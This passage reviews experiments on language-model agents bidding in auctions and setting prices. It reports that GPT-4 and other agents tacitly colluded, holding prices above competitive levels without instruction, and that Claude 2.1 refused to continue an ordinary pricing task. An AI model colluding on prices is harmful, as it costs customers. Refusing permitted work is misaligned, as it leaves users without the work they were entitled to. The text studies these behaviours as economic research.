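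### A new description and a new closing time

If agents find the same auctions hard as people do, a change that helps people should help agents too. People bid more truthfully in a sealed second-price auction when it is presented as a clock auction, in which the price rises and bidders drop out. Shah and colleagues therefore kept the rules the same but told agents to think of their sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out.

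| Model | Error before | Error after | Bids within 2% of value, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |

Only GPT-4o clearly improved. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error fell slightly, but it went from bidding too high to bidding a little too low, and far fewer of its bids were truthful. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error nearly doubled. Shah and colleagues say it had little room to improve because it was already close to truthful, but that would explain a lack of change, not a larger error. The comparison with people is also inexact, because people watched a clock play out after submitting their bids, while the agents only read about one.

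The other test used a simplified version of eBay. Each bidder enters a maximum, and the site raises their bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. Auctions on the real eBay close at a fixed time, and many people wait until the last moments to bid so that rivals have no time to respond. Late bidding was much less common on Amazon's early auction site, which extended an auction when a late bid came in.

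Shah and colleagues ran 30 auctions with a fixed close and 30 with extensions, each with ten scheduled periods. The winner made its final bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of the fixed-close auctions, compared with 7% of those with extensions. With extensions, the winner typically made its final bid around the middle of the auction. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Human bidders also tend to bid later under a fixed close, though the agents may do so for different reasons. Waiting is sensible under a fixed close if rivals react to early bids, so an agent doesn't need human habits to do it.

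### Newer models, and a new kind of mistake

Models like GPT-4o bid better in a second-price auction when the prompt explains a point they otherwise miss, that their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. When Zhu and colleagues added this explanation, the average error across four older models fell from $3.20 to $1.95, though none of the 600 plans the agents wrote under this prompt repeated the point. Asking agents to think about what the other bidders would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93, perhaps because it encouraged them to treat the auction as a guessing game.

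Bids in first-price auctions can also change with the wording of the prompt. Fish and colleagues found that when two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, they bid well below value under one prompt, which may be a form of collusion, and almost the full value under another.

Newer models make few of these errors. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions and found an average error of 3 cents under the standard description. Many of the models' plans included a proof that bidding one's value is best.

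Zhu and colleagues then reworded the description of the same auction. The new text called the highest bid by any other player the agent's "price to win", and said that an agent bidding more than this would win and pay that price. Both GPT-5 models still bid their values. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70. Many of Sonnet 5's plans correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, but this was a second-price auction. With three bidders, the best first-price bid is two-thirds of one's value. Values averaged $24.50, so bidding this way would be about $8 too low on average, close to Sonnet 5's error. In an earlier experiment with people, a similar description had no reliable effect on bids.

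## Do AI sellers keep prices high, as human sellers sometimes do?

Two shops that sell similar goods compete every day and can see what the other charged yesterday, whereas two bidders in a one-off auction may never meet again. In the two-seller market described at the start, where a unit costs 1 to make, each seller earns about 22 a period if both charge the competitive price of 1.47, and about 34 if both charge 1.92. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns about 41 and the other's profit falls to about 20.

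In a market that continues, whether the cut is profitable depends on how the rival responds. Suppose the rival responds by charging the competitive price of 1.47 for one period, and the first seller does the same. The first seller gains about 7 from the cut but loses more than 11 in the period at the competitive price. So a seller that expects this response earns more by staying at 1.92. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement or communication. They call a price above the competitive one supracompetitive.

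In theory, the threat of punishment can keep prices high only if nobody knows when the market will end. Nobody can punish a price cut made in a known last period, so sellers would cut prices then. They would therefore have no reason to keep prices high in the period before, and so on back to the first period. The same reasoning applied to the share that was always worth 14.

### Pairs of people, and larger groups

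In experiments, human sellers keep prices high mostly when there are only two of them. In *Price competition and market concentration*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) had each person name a number from 2 to 100, which stood for a price, and whoever named the lowest number earned that amount. In groups of three or four, the winning number came close to 2 within ten rounds, while in pairs it stayed well above 2. Fear of retaliation for undercutting cannot explain the high numbers in pairs, because the experimenters regrouped people at random after every round.

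In other experiments, sellers engage in what economists call Cournot competition. They choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two to five sellers. It found some collusion in pairs, roughly competitive output in groups of three, and no collusion in groups of four or five. Later experiments also found more collusion among fewer sellers. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites one from 2018 in which sellers who could not communicate colluded more in groups of four than in groups of six, and most in pairs.

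Pairs of sellers may need a long time to start colluding. In one earlier experiment, people competed hard for the first 25 to 50 periods, then slowly became more collusive over 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found the same pattern in pairs, but none of their four-seller markets became permanently collusive.

Prices can also settle at a particular level because sellers copy each other. *24* reports an experiment with two, three or four sellers in each market. Average prices fell as the number of sellers rose, and markets with more than two sellers most often settled at a price of 24. A simple model of imitation reproduces this result.

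### Programs that learned by trial and error

Before language models, researchers studied this question with Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a score for every price it could charge in each situation, raises the scores of prices that prove profitable, and gradually chooses high-scoring prices more often. *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) showed that two of these programs can reach prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The programs punished price cuts, with the punishment fading over several periods. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether language models, which need no such training, would also keep prices high.

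### Two GPT-4 agents and two prompts

Fish and colleagues used the same market as Calvano and colleagues. A formula that the agents never see determines sales:

units sold by seller 1 = 100 × A / (A + B + 1)

Here A = e^((2 − seller 1's price)/0.25), and B is the same expression with seller 2's price. The 2 represents the products' quality, and the 0.25 represents how different the products are. A smaller number in place of 0.25 would make customers quicker to switch. The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy nothing. About 6 in 100 potential customers buy nothing if both sellers charge 1.47, and about 27 in 100 buy nothing if both charge 1.92.

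Each run lasted 300 periods, but the prompt left out when the market would end and what kind of rival the agent faced. It included the agent's unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy (4.51 in one example with a cost of 1). Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 3.2 or 10 in two-thirds of the runs, in case the agents were sensitive to the size of the numbers. The figures below are converted back to a cost of 1.

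The study used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could price well as a monopolist. In all three test runs without a competitor, it found a nearly optimal price within 100 periods. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

Fish and colleagues then ran the two-seller market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first, called the profit prompt here, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, suggested risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

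Prices stayed above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the undercutting prompt, about halfway between 1.47 and 1.92. They were clearly higher with the profit prompt, sometimes exceeding 1.92, and the two sellers' combined profits were close to the maximum possible. Prices also remained above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one seller had a better product.

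The undercutting prompt seems to have lowered prices by changing how much weight the agents gave to something they already knew. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents with each prompt whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more, and all 40 answers were yes.

Feinberg and Husted found in a 1993 experiment that people collude less when later profits count for less. Fish and colleagues ran a loosely comparable test on AI agents by adding to the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In 12 runs, the average price stayed at 1.69. But they did not tell the agents how much less later profits were worth. If a price cut would bring prices down to 1.47 permanently, even a fully rational seller should stay at 1.92 as long as next period's profit is worth at least 40% of this period's. So the agents' failure to respond was not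 necessarily a mistake.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, using the profit prompt in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit per seller was 27.2, less than halfway from the competitive level of 22.3 to the joint maximum of 33.8. GPT-5.2 still kept prices high, but it profited less from this than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. A few runs with excessive or very unequal prices may have raised the average price and lowered the average profit.

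Wording had a similar effect in the repeated first-price auctions from the previous section. Two GPT-4 agents placed the same value on an item and learned after each auction what bid would have been enough to win. In a single auction, competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. When the agents were told that lower bids mean lower payments, each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, so the winning bid averaged about 77% of it. When they were told that higher bids win more often, each earned only 0.6%. Each result comes from 12 runs. Some of the difference may reflect agents following the hint in each prompt.

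Fish and colleagues show that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 agents can arrive at high prices without instructions to collude. They did not run any of these markets with people, so their results don't show whether human pairs would have charged less in the same market over 300 periods.

### Writing "avoid a price war" into an agent's notes

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans the agents wrote for themselves. Of 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, in which sellers repeatedly undercut each other. A language model that compares sentences by meaning classified 221 of these as being about avoiding a price war, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

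Fish and colleagues tested whether a sentence in an agent's plans affects the price it sets, using a method they call implantation. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", deleted its other notes, and had it set the price for that period again. They did this with three such sentences for both agents in all 42 runs, in each period from 2 to 13, and collected 3,024 new prices.

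On average, these prices were 0.039 higher than the original ones, about 9% of the gap between 1.47 and 1.92. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues take the smaller increase as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. Implanting sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

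The experiment shows that the content of the notes affects prices. Deleting the other notes could have changed prices by itself, but that would not explain why one kind of sentence raised prices and the other lowered them. The experiment is weaker evidence that concern about price wars keeps prices high in ordinary runs, because fewer than 3 in 1,000 sentences mentioned a price war. It is also not surprising that an agent follows an instruction it finds in its own plans.

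### People and models choose from the same rules

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues compared people and language models directly in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026). They based their market on online platforms such as Amazon, where many sellers use software that changes prices by simple rules.

In this market, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a whole-number price from 2 to 10. Each period, the cheaper seller sells one unit, with ties broken at random. Before the market opens, each seller chooses a starting price, a rule to follow after making a sale and a rule to follow after missing one. A rule can keep the current price, set a fixed one, or adjust the price relative to the seller's own last price or the rival's. A program then runs 50 periods, applying the two sellers' rules alternately to update their prices. Each pair plays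 five of these games, and the sellers can revise their rules between games.

If both sellers charge 2, each earns an average of 1 per period, and if both charge 10, each earns 5. A pair can sustain a price of 10 if each seller keeps its price after making a sale and matches its rival's price after missing one, because a seller that undercuts soon has to share the market at the lower price. Knowing when the game ends doesn't change this, since no rule can single out the last period.

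The language models were Llama 3.3 from Meta, Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba and GLM-5 from Zhipu AI. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested Qwen and GLM-5 with reasoning on and off, making five versions. The models received nearly the same instructions as people did, including the promise of £1.50 per point of average profit.

When each version played against itself in 50 pairs, Llama set lower prices than people who had no help, and GLM-5 with reasoning set the highest prices of any model or group of people. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe the versions without reasoning inconsistently. They write in their introduction that such models reached low prices, but in their results section that the more advanced models set higher prices than people.

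They also ran 75 new pairs that covered every combination of the five versions. The table compares these pairs with three groups of people. The market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices, averaged over all periods and games. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Sellers | Pairs | Average market price |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 88 | 3.43 |
| People warned about price wars | 82 | 4.13 |
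| People warned and offered a ready-made matching rule | 82 | 5.28 |
| AI, all combinations | 75 | 3.55 |
| AI, both sellers with reasoning | 15 | 5.20 |
| AI, at most one seller with reasoning | 60 | 3.14 |

On average, the AI pairs charged about the same as unaided people, and the small difference could be due to chance. But prices were about 50% higher than among unaided people when both AI sellers used reasoning, and slightly lower in the other pairs.

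The difference comes from the rules that people and models chose. Among people without help, about a third of the rules undercut the rival's last price or lowered the seller's own, and only 8% were tit-for-tat, which matches the rival's price. Most of the models, particularly those with reasoning, settled on tit-for-tat with a high starting price. People chose tit-for-tat 40% of the time when the software recommended it and let them select it with a click. The reasoning models therefore reached on their own the prices that people reached only with that recommendation.

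A warning about price wars led people to charge more too. It raised their average price by 0.70, about 9% of the distance from 2 to 10, the same share as in the implantation test. The match is probably a coincidence, because the people also read specific tips, such as starting with a high price, and their rules then applied for a whole game.

The people in this experiment were online participants with ten minutes to design their first set of rules, so professional sellers might have priced differently. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with strong cognitive skills favoured high prices. Managers with weaker skills undercut their competitors more often, got into more price wars and earned less. The high prices of reasoning models differ from those of the average participant, but they might therefore resemble those of skilled human sellers.

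### Strategy, caution or too little exploring

Two agents might keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. They might also be cautious and keep any price that has been profitable, or they might not have tried enough lower prices to learn that a cut would increase their profit. The agents' own statements can't establish which explanation is correct. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

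Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, argue that the agents restrict competition deliberately. Their agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. GPT-4 found the most profitable choices in all three runs against a program that always produced the competitive quantity, and in all three runs against one that always made the best reply to the previous period.

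When two GPT-4 agents sold against each other in nine runs of 300 periods, average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level, and at times the price was more than double that level. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "up to 200% above" the competitive level, which would be triple. With five agents, prices were still 12% to 32% above the competitive level, whereas Huck and colleagues found no collusion among five people.

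These results show that GPT-4 can find a good reply to a predictable opponent. They are weaker evidence that two GPT-4 agents hold back output on purpose, because learning is harder when the rival is also experimenting. Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents were able to optimise, since they invested close to the optimal amount throughout. But the optimal investment was almost always the maximum allowed, which is easy to find. Deshpande and Jacobson also calculate that two sellers making best replies would have returned to the competitive output within about three steps, but this calculation uses the profit formula, which the agents did not have.

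The agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues probably charged high prices partly because they explored too little. They charged less when the prompt encouraged them to take risks and undercut, but their prices were still halfway to the joint maximum, so a lack of encouragement is not the whole explanation. A more direct test, which Fish and colleagues did not try, would be to put an agent against a seller that always charges 1.92 and see whether the agent finds the most profitable response, 1.66. GPT-4's success as a monopolist doesn't show whether it would find that price, because a monopolist has nobody to undercut.

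The agents also showed signs of caution. Those given the profit prompt wrote more about keeping prices within a profitable range and less about exploring and undercutting. Their prices sometimes rose above 1.92, which two skilled colluders would have avoided because both would have earned more by charging less.

The evidence that agents use strategy to keep prices high is mixed. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.010 after its rival cut its own by 0.10, and about half of that reduction carried over to the next period. With the undercutting prompt, the agent lowered its price by only 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider these results consistent with agents rewarding and punishing their rivals.

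But a response this small would not deter a seller that understood it. If a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period, a rival with the profit prompt would lower its own by about 0.03 in the next period and by less after that. The cut would earn the first seller about 7, and the rival's response would cost it less than 3 in total. The estimate is an average over ordinary price movements, so agents may punish large cuts more severely. Still, when an agent with the undercutting prompt competed against one with the profit prompt, it charged less and earned more. The GPT-4 agents may have avoided price cuts because they expected retaliation that mostly would not have happened.

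The experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of strategy, because its sellers chose rules that set in advance how they would respond to a price cut. A matching rule shows that a seller would retaliate against a cut, even if the rival never makes one. It is less clear why the models chose such rules. Tit-for-tat is one of the best-known strategies in game theory, so a model may have recalled it from its training text instead of working out that it suited this market.

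## When do high prices among AI sellers break down?

Most of the pricing experiments described so far gave both sellers the same model, the same instructions and the same data. Real competitors are rarely so alike. They may differ in how soon they need sales, whether they buy data on rivals' prices, and what software they run. If prices stay high only when the sellers are alike, these experiments overstate the risk to customers.

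Fish and colleagues found that prices also stayed high in some pairs of unequal sellers, such as when one had a better product. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked at differences in patience and access to data, which in theory matter more.

### Why both sellers must be patient and watchful

In their model, two sellers charge a high price until one of them cuts it, after which both charge the competitive price forever. In the two-seller market from the last section, staying at 1.92 is then worthwhile only for a seller that values profit next period at least 40% as much as profit now. Both sellers have to be that patient, because a price cut by either one ends the high price.

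Data matters because a rival can only punish a price cut that it notices. If the rival notices half of all cuts, the minimum patience needed to keep prices high rises from 40% to about 56%. If it notices one in ten, the minimum is about 87%, and if it never notices, no amount of patience is enough.

Keppo and colleagues then put agents into that two-seller market without telling them any of this theory. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. In the prompt, the researchers told patient agents that each period's profit was worth 95% of the previous period's, and impatient agents that later profits were worth nothing. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The researchers ran each pair ten times, and five times in a smaller check with GPT-5-mini. The percentages compare the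 average price with the competitive price of 1.47.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both impatient | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

Prices moved in the direction the theory predicts, but not to the level it predicts. In the model, one impatient seller is enough to lower prices to 1.47, yet the unequal DeepSeek pairs stayed 10% above that. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient agent's most profitable reply was about 1.55, but it would have earned only 1% more at that price, so it had little incentive to look for it.

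The result for unequal data may also have a different cause from the one in the model. A seller that cannot see its rival's price can still see its own sales, which would fall by about 40% if the rival cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66. In the run described in detail, the agent without data stayed at 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then settled at 1.55, so the two never reached a high price that one of them could secretly undercut.

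GPT-5-mini fits the theory less well than one would think from the percentages. At a price of 2.31, two sellers each earn about 24 a period, barely more than the 22 they would earn at the competitive price. At 2.00, they each earn about 33. Unequal patience therefore lowered prices but probably raised profits. The impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged just above cost and earned about 2 each, although either could have earned about 8 in the same period by charging 1.33.

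### A smaller model and a different kind of program

A difference in model size barely affected prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter one, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as with two large agents. Prices took longer to converge, however, at 458 periods instead of 195. They describe the larger agent as a leader. In one run, it held its price fairly steady at about 1.82 for the first 344 periods while the smaller agent experimented more. The smaller agent then settled at about 1.80 and the larger one at 1.75. Both agents use versions of the same DeepSeek model, so this result may not carry over to models from different companies.

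A patient agent paired with a Q-learning program, one of the trial-and-error learners described earlier, never reached a stable high price. Keppo and colleagues first trained the program against a copy of itself. They then tested two versions against the agent, one that had stopped learning and one that kept learning as it competed. After 1,000 periods, the lower of the two sellers' prices averaged 1.51 with the first version and 1.58 with the second.

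Keppo and colleagues conclude that the Q-learning program disrupts collusion entirely. That seems too strong for the second version, because 1.58 is as high as the average price in the pairs with unequal data. A program that keeps jumping between prices will also fail the 5% test, no matter how high its prices are.

### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with up to five patient agents and found that collusion took longer to form when there were more agents. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as sellers join. The last two columns below give the competitive price for each number of sellers and the price that would maximise their combined profit, both calculated from the demand formula.

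| Sellers | Periods until prices converged | Price | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three agents did better than two. They reached exactly the price that maximizes joint profit, 2.00, though they may have picked it because it is a round number. Five agents priced about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, although they look almost competitive if compared with 1.47, which they exceeded by only 3%. The 15% is probably an underestimate, because it is based on the lowest price in the final period rather than an average.

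Other models respond to a third seller in different ways. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares markets of two and three sellers for eight models. Three leading commercial models kept prices above the competitive level in both markets, but the gap was smaller with three sellers. Two of the open models, which had priced very low in pairs, competed less fiercely when there were three sellers.

In the experiments of Huck and colleagues with human sellers, a third seller was usually enough to end collusion. Among the AI agents, collusion broke down only with four or more sellers, and less completely. The comparison is loose because the people chose quantities and the agents chose prices. The DeepSeek runs also stopped once prices had matched for 100 periods, so nobody knows whether the three agents would have stayed at 2.00.

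### Identical goods and two ways to set up an agent

In all these markets the products differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales. Customers buy 1,000 units a period at any price up to 0.36, and each unit costs the seller 0.10. Most of the programs choose among 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart.

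If both sellers charge 0.139, three steps above cost, each earns 19.5. Either could drop its price one step, take the whole market and earn 26. At 0.126, a seller earns 13 whether it shares the market or undercuts, so it gains nothing by undercutting. Bichler and colleagues therefore treat prices from 0.100 to 0.126 as competitive.

Standard learning algorithms mostly end up at competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues ran seven of them in all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against itself, and 25 pairings reached the competitive range. Pairings of algorithms that learned only from trying out their own prices were slow, typically needing about 600,000 periods.

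Bichler and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash language model in two main ways. One, the *full-history set-up*, is close to the design of Fish and colleagues and includes their profit prompt. In every period, the model receives its notes and the full record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and outputs a single price.

In the *summary set-up*, the program calls the model once every 25 periods. Before each call, it condenses the agent's last 75 periods into a table with one row for each price the agent has tried, showing how often it charged that price, its average sales and profit, and whether profit was rising or falling. The rival's prices do not appear. The model also sees its notes and its previous answer, and replies with a probability for each of the 21 prices. The program draws a price from those probabilities in each of the next 25 periods. The prompt is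 neutral and only asks for prices that perform well.

When both sellers used the full-history set-up, the market price averaged 0.322 over five runs, and customers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When both used the summary set-up, the price averaged 0.113 over ten runs, one step above cost, and customers kept 95%. The price also ended at 0.113 in a version of the summary set-up with the profit prompt and a decision every 50 periods, so the neutral prompt is not the reason for the low prices.

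### What the agent sees matters more than how it answers

To find out which part of the set-up made the difference, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with slightly different products, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-profit price is 1.92. They changed parts of the full-history set-up and ran each version five times.

| Change to the full-history set-up | Average price |
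|---|---|
| None | 1.91 |
| Agent picks from a list of 21 prices | 1.95 |
| Agent gives probabilities for those prices | 1.94 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 1.73 |
| History summarised | 1.71 |
| History summarised and rival's prices hidden | 1.61 |
| Both of these, and agent gives probabilities | 1.59 |
| All three, with a decision every 50 periods | 1.53 |

The form of the answer made almost no difference, while each change to the data removed a large part of the price increase. The exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain because results with hidden prices varied widely between runs. Showing agents less data did not by itself prevent high prices. Agents that saw a full record of only the last five periods, and picked from the list, still charged more than the joint-profit price.

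The agents' notes suggest an explanation. A keyword search found that 98% of notes in the unchanged set-up discussed the rival, such as how it might react or how to avoid a price war. When agents chose from the list, with summarised histories and hidden prices, only 3% to 6% of notes did. Those agents wrote mostly about which of their own prices had worked. An agent that can't see its rival may conclude that a high price failed because it was a bad price, when the rival could have undercut it.

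These experiments did not test whether people would respond to such a table in the same way. The closest human result is from the last section, in which people charged more when their pricing software offered a ready-made matching rule. But those sellers received a recommendation rather than a different view of the same data.

### One agent holds the price up and the other undercuts it

Bichler and colleagues also paired the two kinds of agent in the market for identical goods. To keep the timing equal, they used a version of the summary agent that decides every period and has the profit prompt. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so we can't tell how typical it is.

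In one run, both agents could see each other's prices. After about 45 periods of low and unstable prices, both moved to the top of the range. The full-history agent charged 0.36 in every one of the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price in two-thirds of them and charged one step less in the rest, when it won the whole market. It earned 66% of the combined profit over those 100 periods, and the market price averaged 0.356.

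The full-history agent tolerated this and had some reason to, since it still earned about 87 a period, compared with 6.5 for each seller at a shared price of 0.113. But the high price was an unequal arrangement, and a test that checks only for matching prices could miss it.

Hiding the full-history agent's prices from the summary agent lowered the market price to 0.26, still more than twice the 0.113 reached when both sellers were summary agents. The summary agent learned from its own sales that high prices worked, and it followed its rival's price upwards, usually staying below it. The full-history agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. The summary agent earned 71% of the profit. Hiding prices therefore does not reliably make a market competitive, even though it lowered prices when both agents were the same.

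Simpler programs could either sustain the high price or end it. One rule raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it after a period without sales. The full-history agent began matching this rule's price in the third period, so both kept selling, and their prices reached 0.36 by period 21. Coin betting, a more sophisticated algorithm, used the rival's prices to calculate what each of its own possible prices would have earned. It stayed a step or two below the agent's price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

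These were single runs too, but together with the Q-learning results they suggest that a different kind of rival breaks up high prices only if it keeps taking customers from the agent that holds the price up. Being different does not seem to be enough, since the rule that climbed to 0.36 was at least as unlike a language model as coin betting was.

Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices in this market either. Three full-history agents charged an average of 0.26 over the last 100 periods, and four all charged 0.36 from period 74 onwards. But the price fell to between 0.112 and 0.118 in three-seller markets that mixed the two set-ups.

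### A warning, a penalty and a random competitor

The differences so far arose from how each firm set up its agent. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three interventions meant to lower prices. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues, using either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt from that study. Garra ran each combination seven times.

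The simplest intervention added two sentences to the prompt warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. Profits themselves did not change.

The second intervention reduced the profits that agents saw, without telling them why. Each period, the program estimated the chance that a regulator would notice the high prices. This chance grew the further prices rose above the competitive level and the longer they stayed there. The program multiplied it by the damages each seller had built up through overcharging, and subtracted the result from the profit shown to that seller. If both sellers stayed at 1.92, each one's profit would eventually fall from 34 to about 18, less than the 22 it could earn at the competitive price.

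The third added a seller that ignored the others and charged a random price close to 1.47. This seller also lowers the competitive price for the two agents from 1.47 to 1.39. The profits in the last column are rough calculations that assume both agents charge the average price.

| Intervention | Price with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt | Competitive price | Profit per agent with profit prompt |
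|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 31 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 27 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 24 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 12 |

With the undercutting prompt, prices were already slightly below the competitive level, so there was little to correct. With the profit prompt, the warning removed a little over half of the price increase, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The penalty removed most of the increase, and three runs ended above the competitive price. With so few runs, the difference between the warning and the penalty could be partly due to chance.

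Once the penalty had lowered prices, it took only a small share of the agents' profits, averaging 4.7% over the last 50 periods with the profit prompt and 1.6% with the undercutting prompt. Most of the fall in profit came from the lower prices. A keyword search of the agents' notes found no clear sign that they had guessed a regulator was involved, so they probably learned that high prices earned them less. The program could calculate the penalty only because it had the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

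Instructions can have a much larger effect than Garra's warning did. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price, each agent would earn only about 2 a period, a tenth of what it would earn under normal competition, and few firms would accept so little profit.

The random seller pushed prices down furthest, and all seven runs with each prompt ended below the new competitive price. Garra points out that some of the fall is ordinary competition from an extra seller. But when Keppo and colleagues added a third seller, the average price rose from 1.80 to 2.00. The two experiments used different models, which may explain part of the contrast. The added sellers also differed, since Keppo and colleagues added another copy of the same patient agent, while the random seller ignored its rivals' prices.

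## How do AI agents bargain and trade when one side knows more?

Customers in the pricing experiments knew what they were buying, but a driver whose car makes a strange noise doesn't know what repair she needs. The mechanic can find out whether it's a small repair or a big one, and the driver has to take the mechanic's word for it. Even if the car runs well after a big repair, she can't tell whether a small one would have been enough. Economists call such a service a credence good, because the buyer has to take its value on trust. Medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city are other examples.

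Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways the mechanic can cheat. Overtreatment means doing more than the car needs. Undertreatment means doing too little, so the driver pays for a car that still doesn't work. Overcharging means billing for work the mechanic didn't do.

### How prices tempt a seller to cheat

In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, half the buyers have a small problem and half have a big one. A small repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big repair costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer whose problem is fixed gains 10 minus the price, and a buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6. Each seller posts a price for each repair. Buyers see the prices but don't know which problem they have.

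The seller's mark-up on a repair is its price minus its cost. If the mark-ups on the two repairs differ, the seller earns more from one than from the other, whichever one the buyer needs. The table shows what happens when buyers can see which repair they got and pay that repair's price.

| Price of small and big repair | Mark-ups | Most profitable choice | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
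| 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | Always the small repair | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Always the big repair | 2 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Either, so honesty costs nothing | 5, if the seller is honest |

If buyers can't see which repair they got, equal mark-ups no longer help. A seller with prices of 3 and 7 can do the small repair, charge for the big one, and earn 5 instead of 1.

Dulleck and colleagues tested three remedies. Under liability, the seller must fix the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under verifiability, the buyer can check which repair the seller did and pays only for that one, which rules out overcharging. With reputation, buyers can recognise a seller and remember how their own earlier visits turned out. In theory, liability or verifiability alone is enough for an efficient market. Verifiability works because buyers should see that sellers are likely to be honest only when they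 earn the same mark-up on every repair, so sellers should set equal mark-ups.

### What human buyers and sellers did

The experiment had 936 participants, all students, who traded for 16 periods in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In the simplest version, each buyer could deal with only one randomly chosen seller per period. Theory predicts no trade in this version without liability or verifiability, but buyers traded about half the time. Sellers did a smaller repair than the buyer needed in 53% of the cases where they could. More than a quarter of sellers did the small repair and charged for the big one in every period, while about as many always did the right repair.

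Making sellers liable raised trade to more than 80% and efficiency from below 20% to above 80%. Verifiability had no significant effect, and sellers rarely posted equal mark-ups. Reputation made little difference to efficiency. When buyers could choose among all four sellers, prices fell and more buyers traded, but efficiency stayed low unless sellers were liable.

### The same market with GPT-5.1

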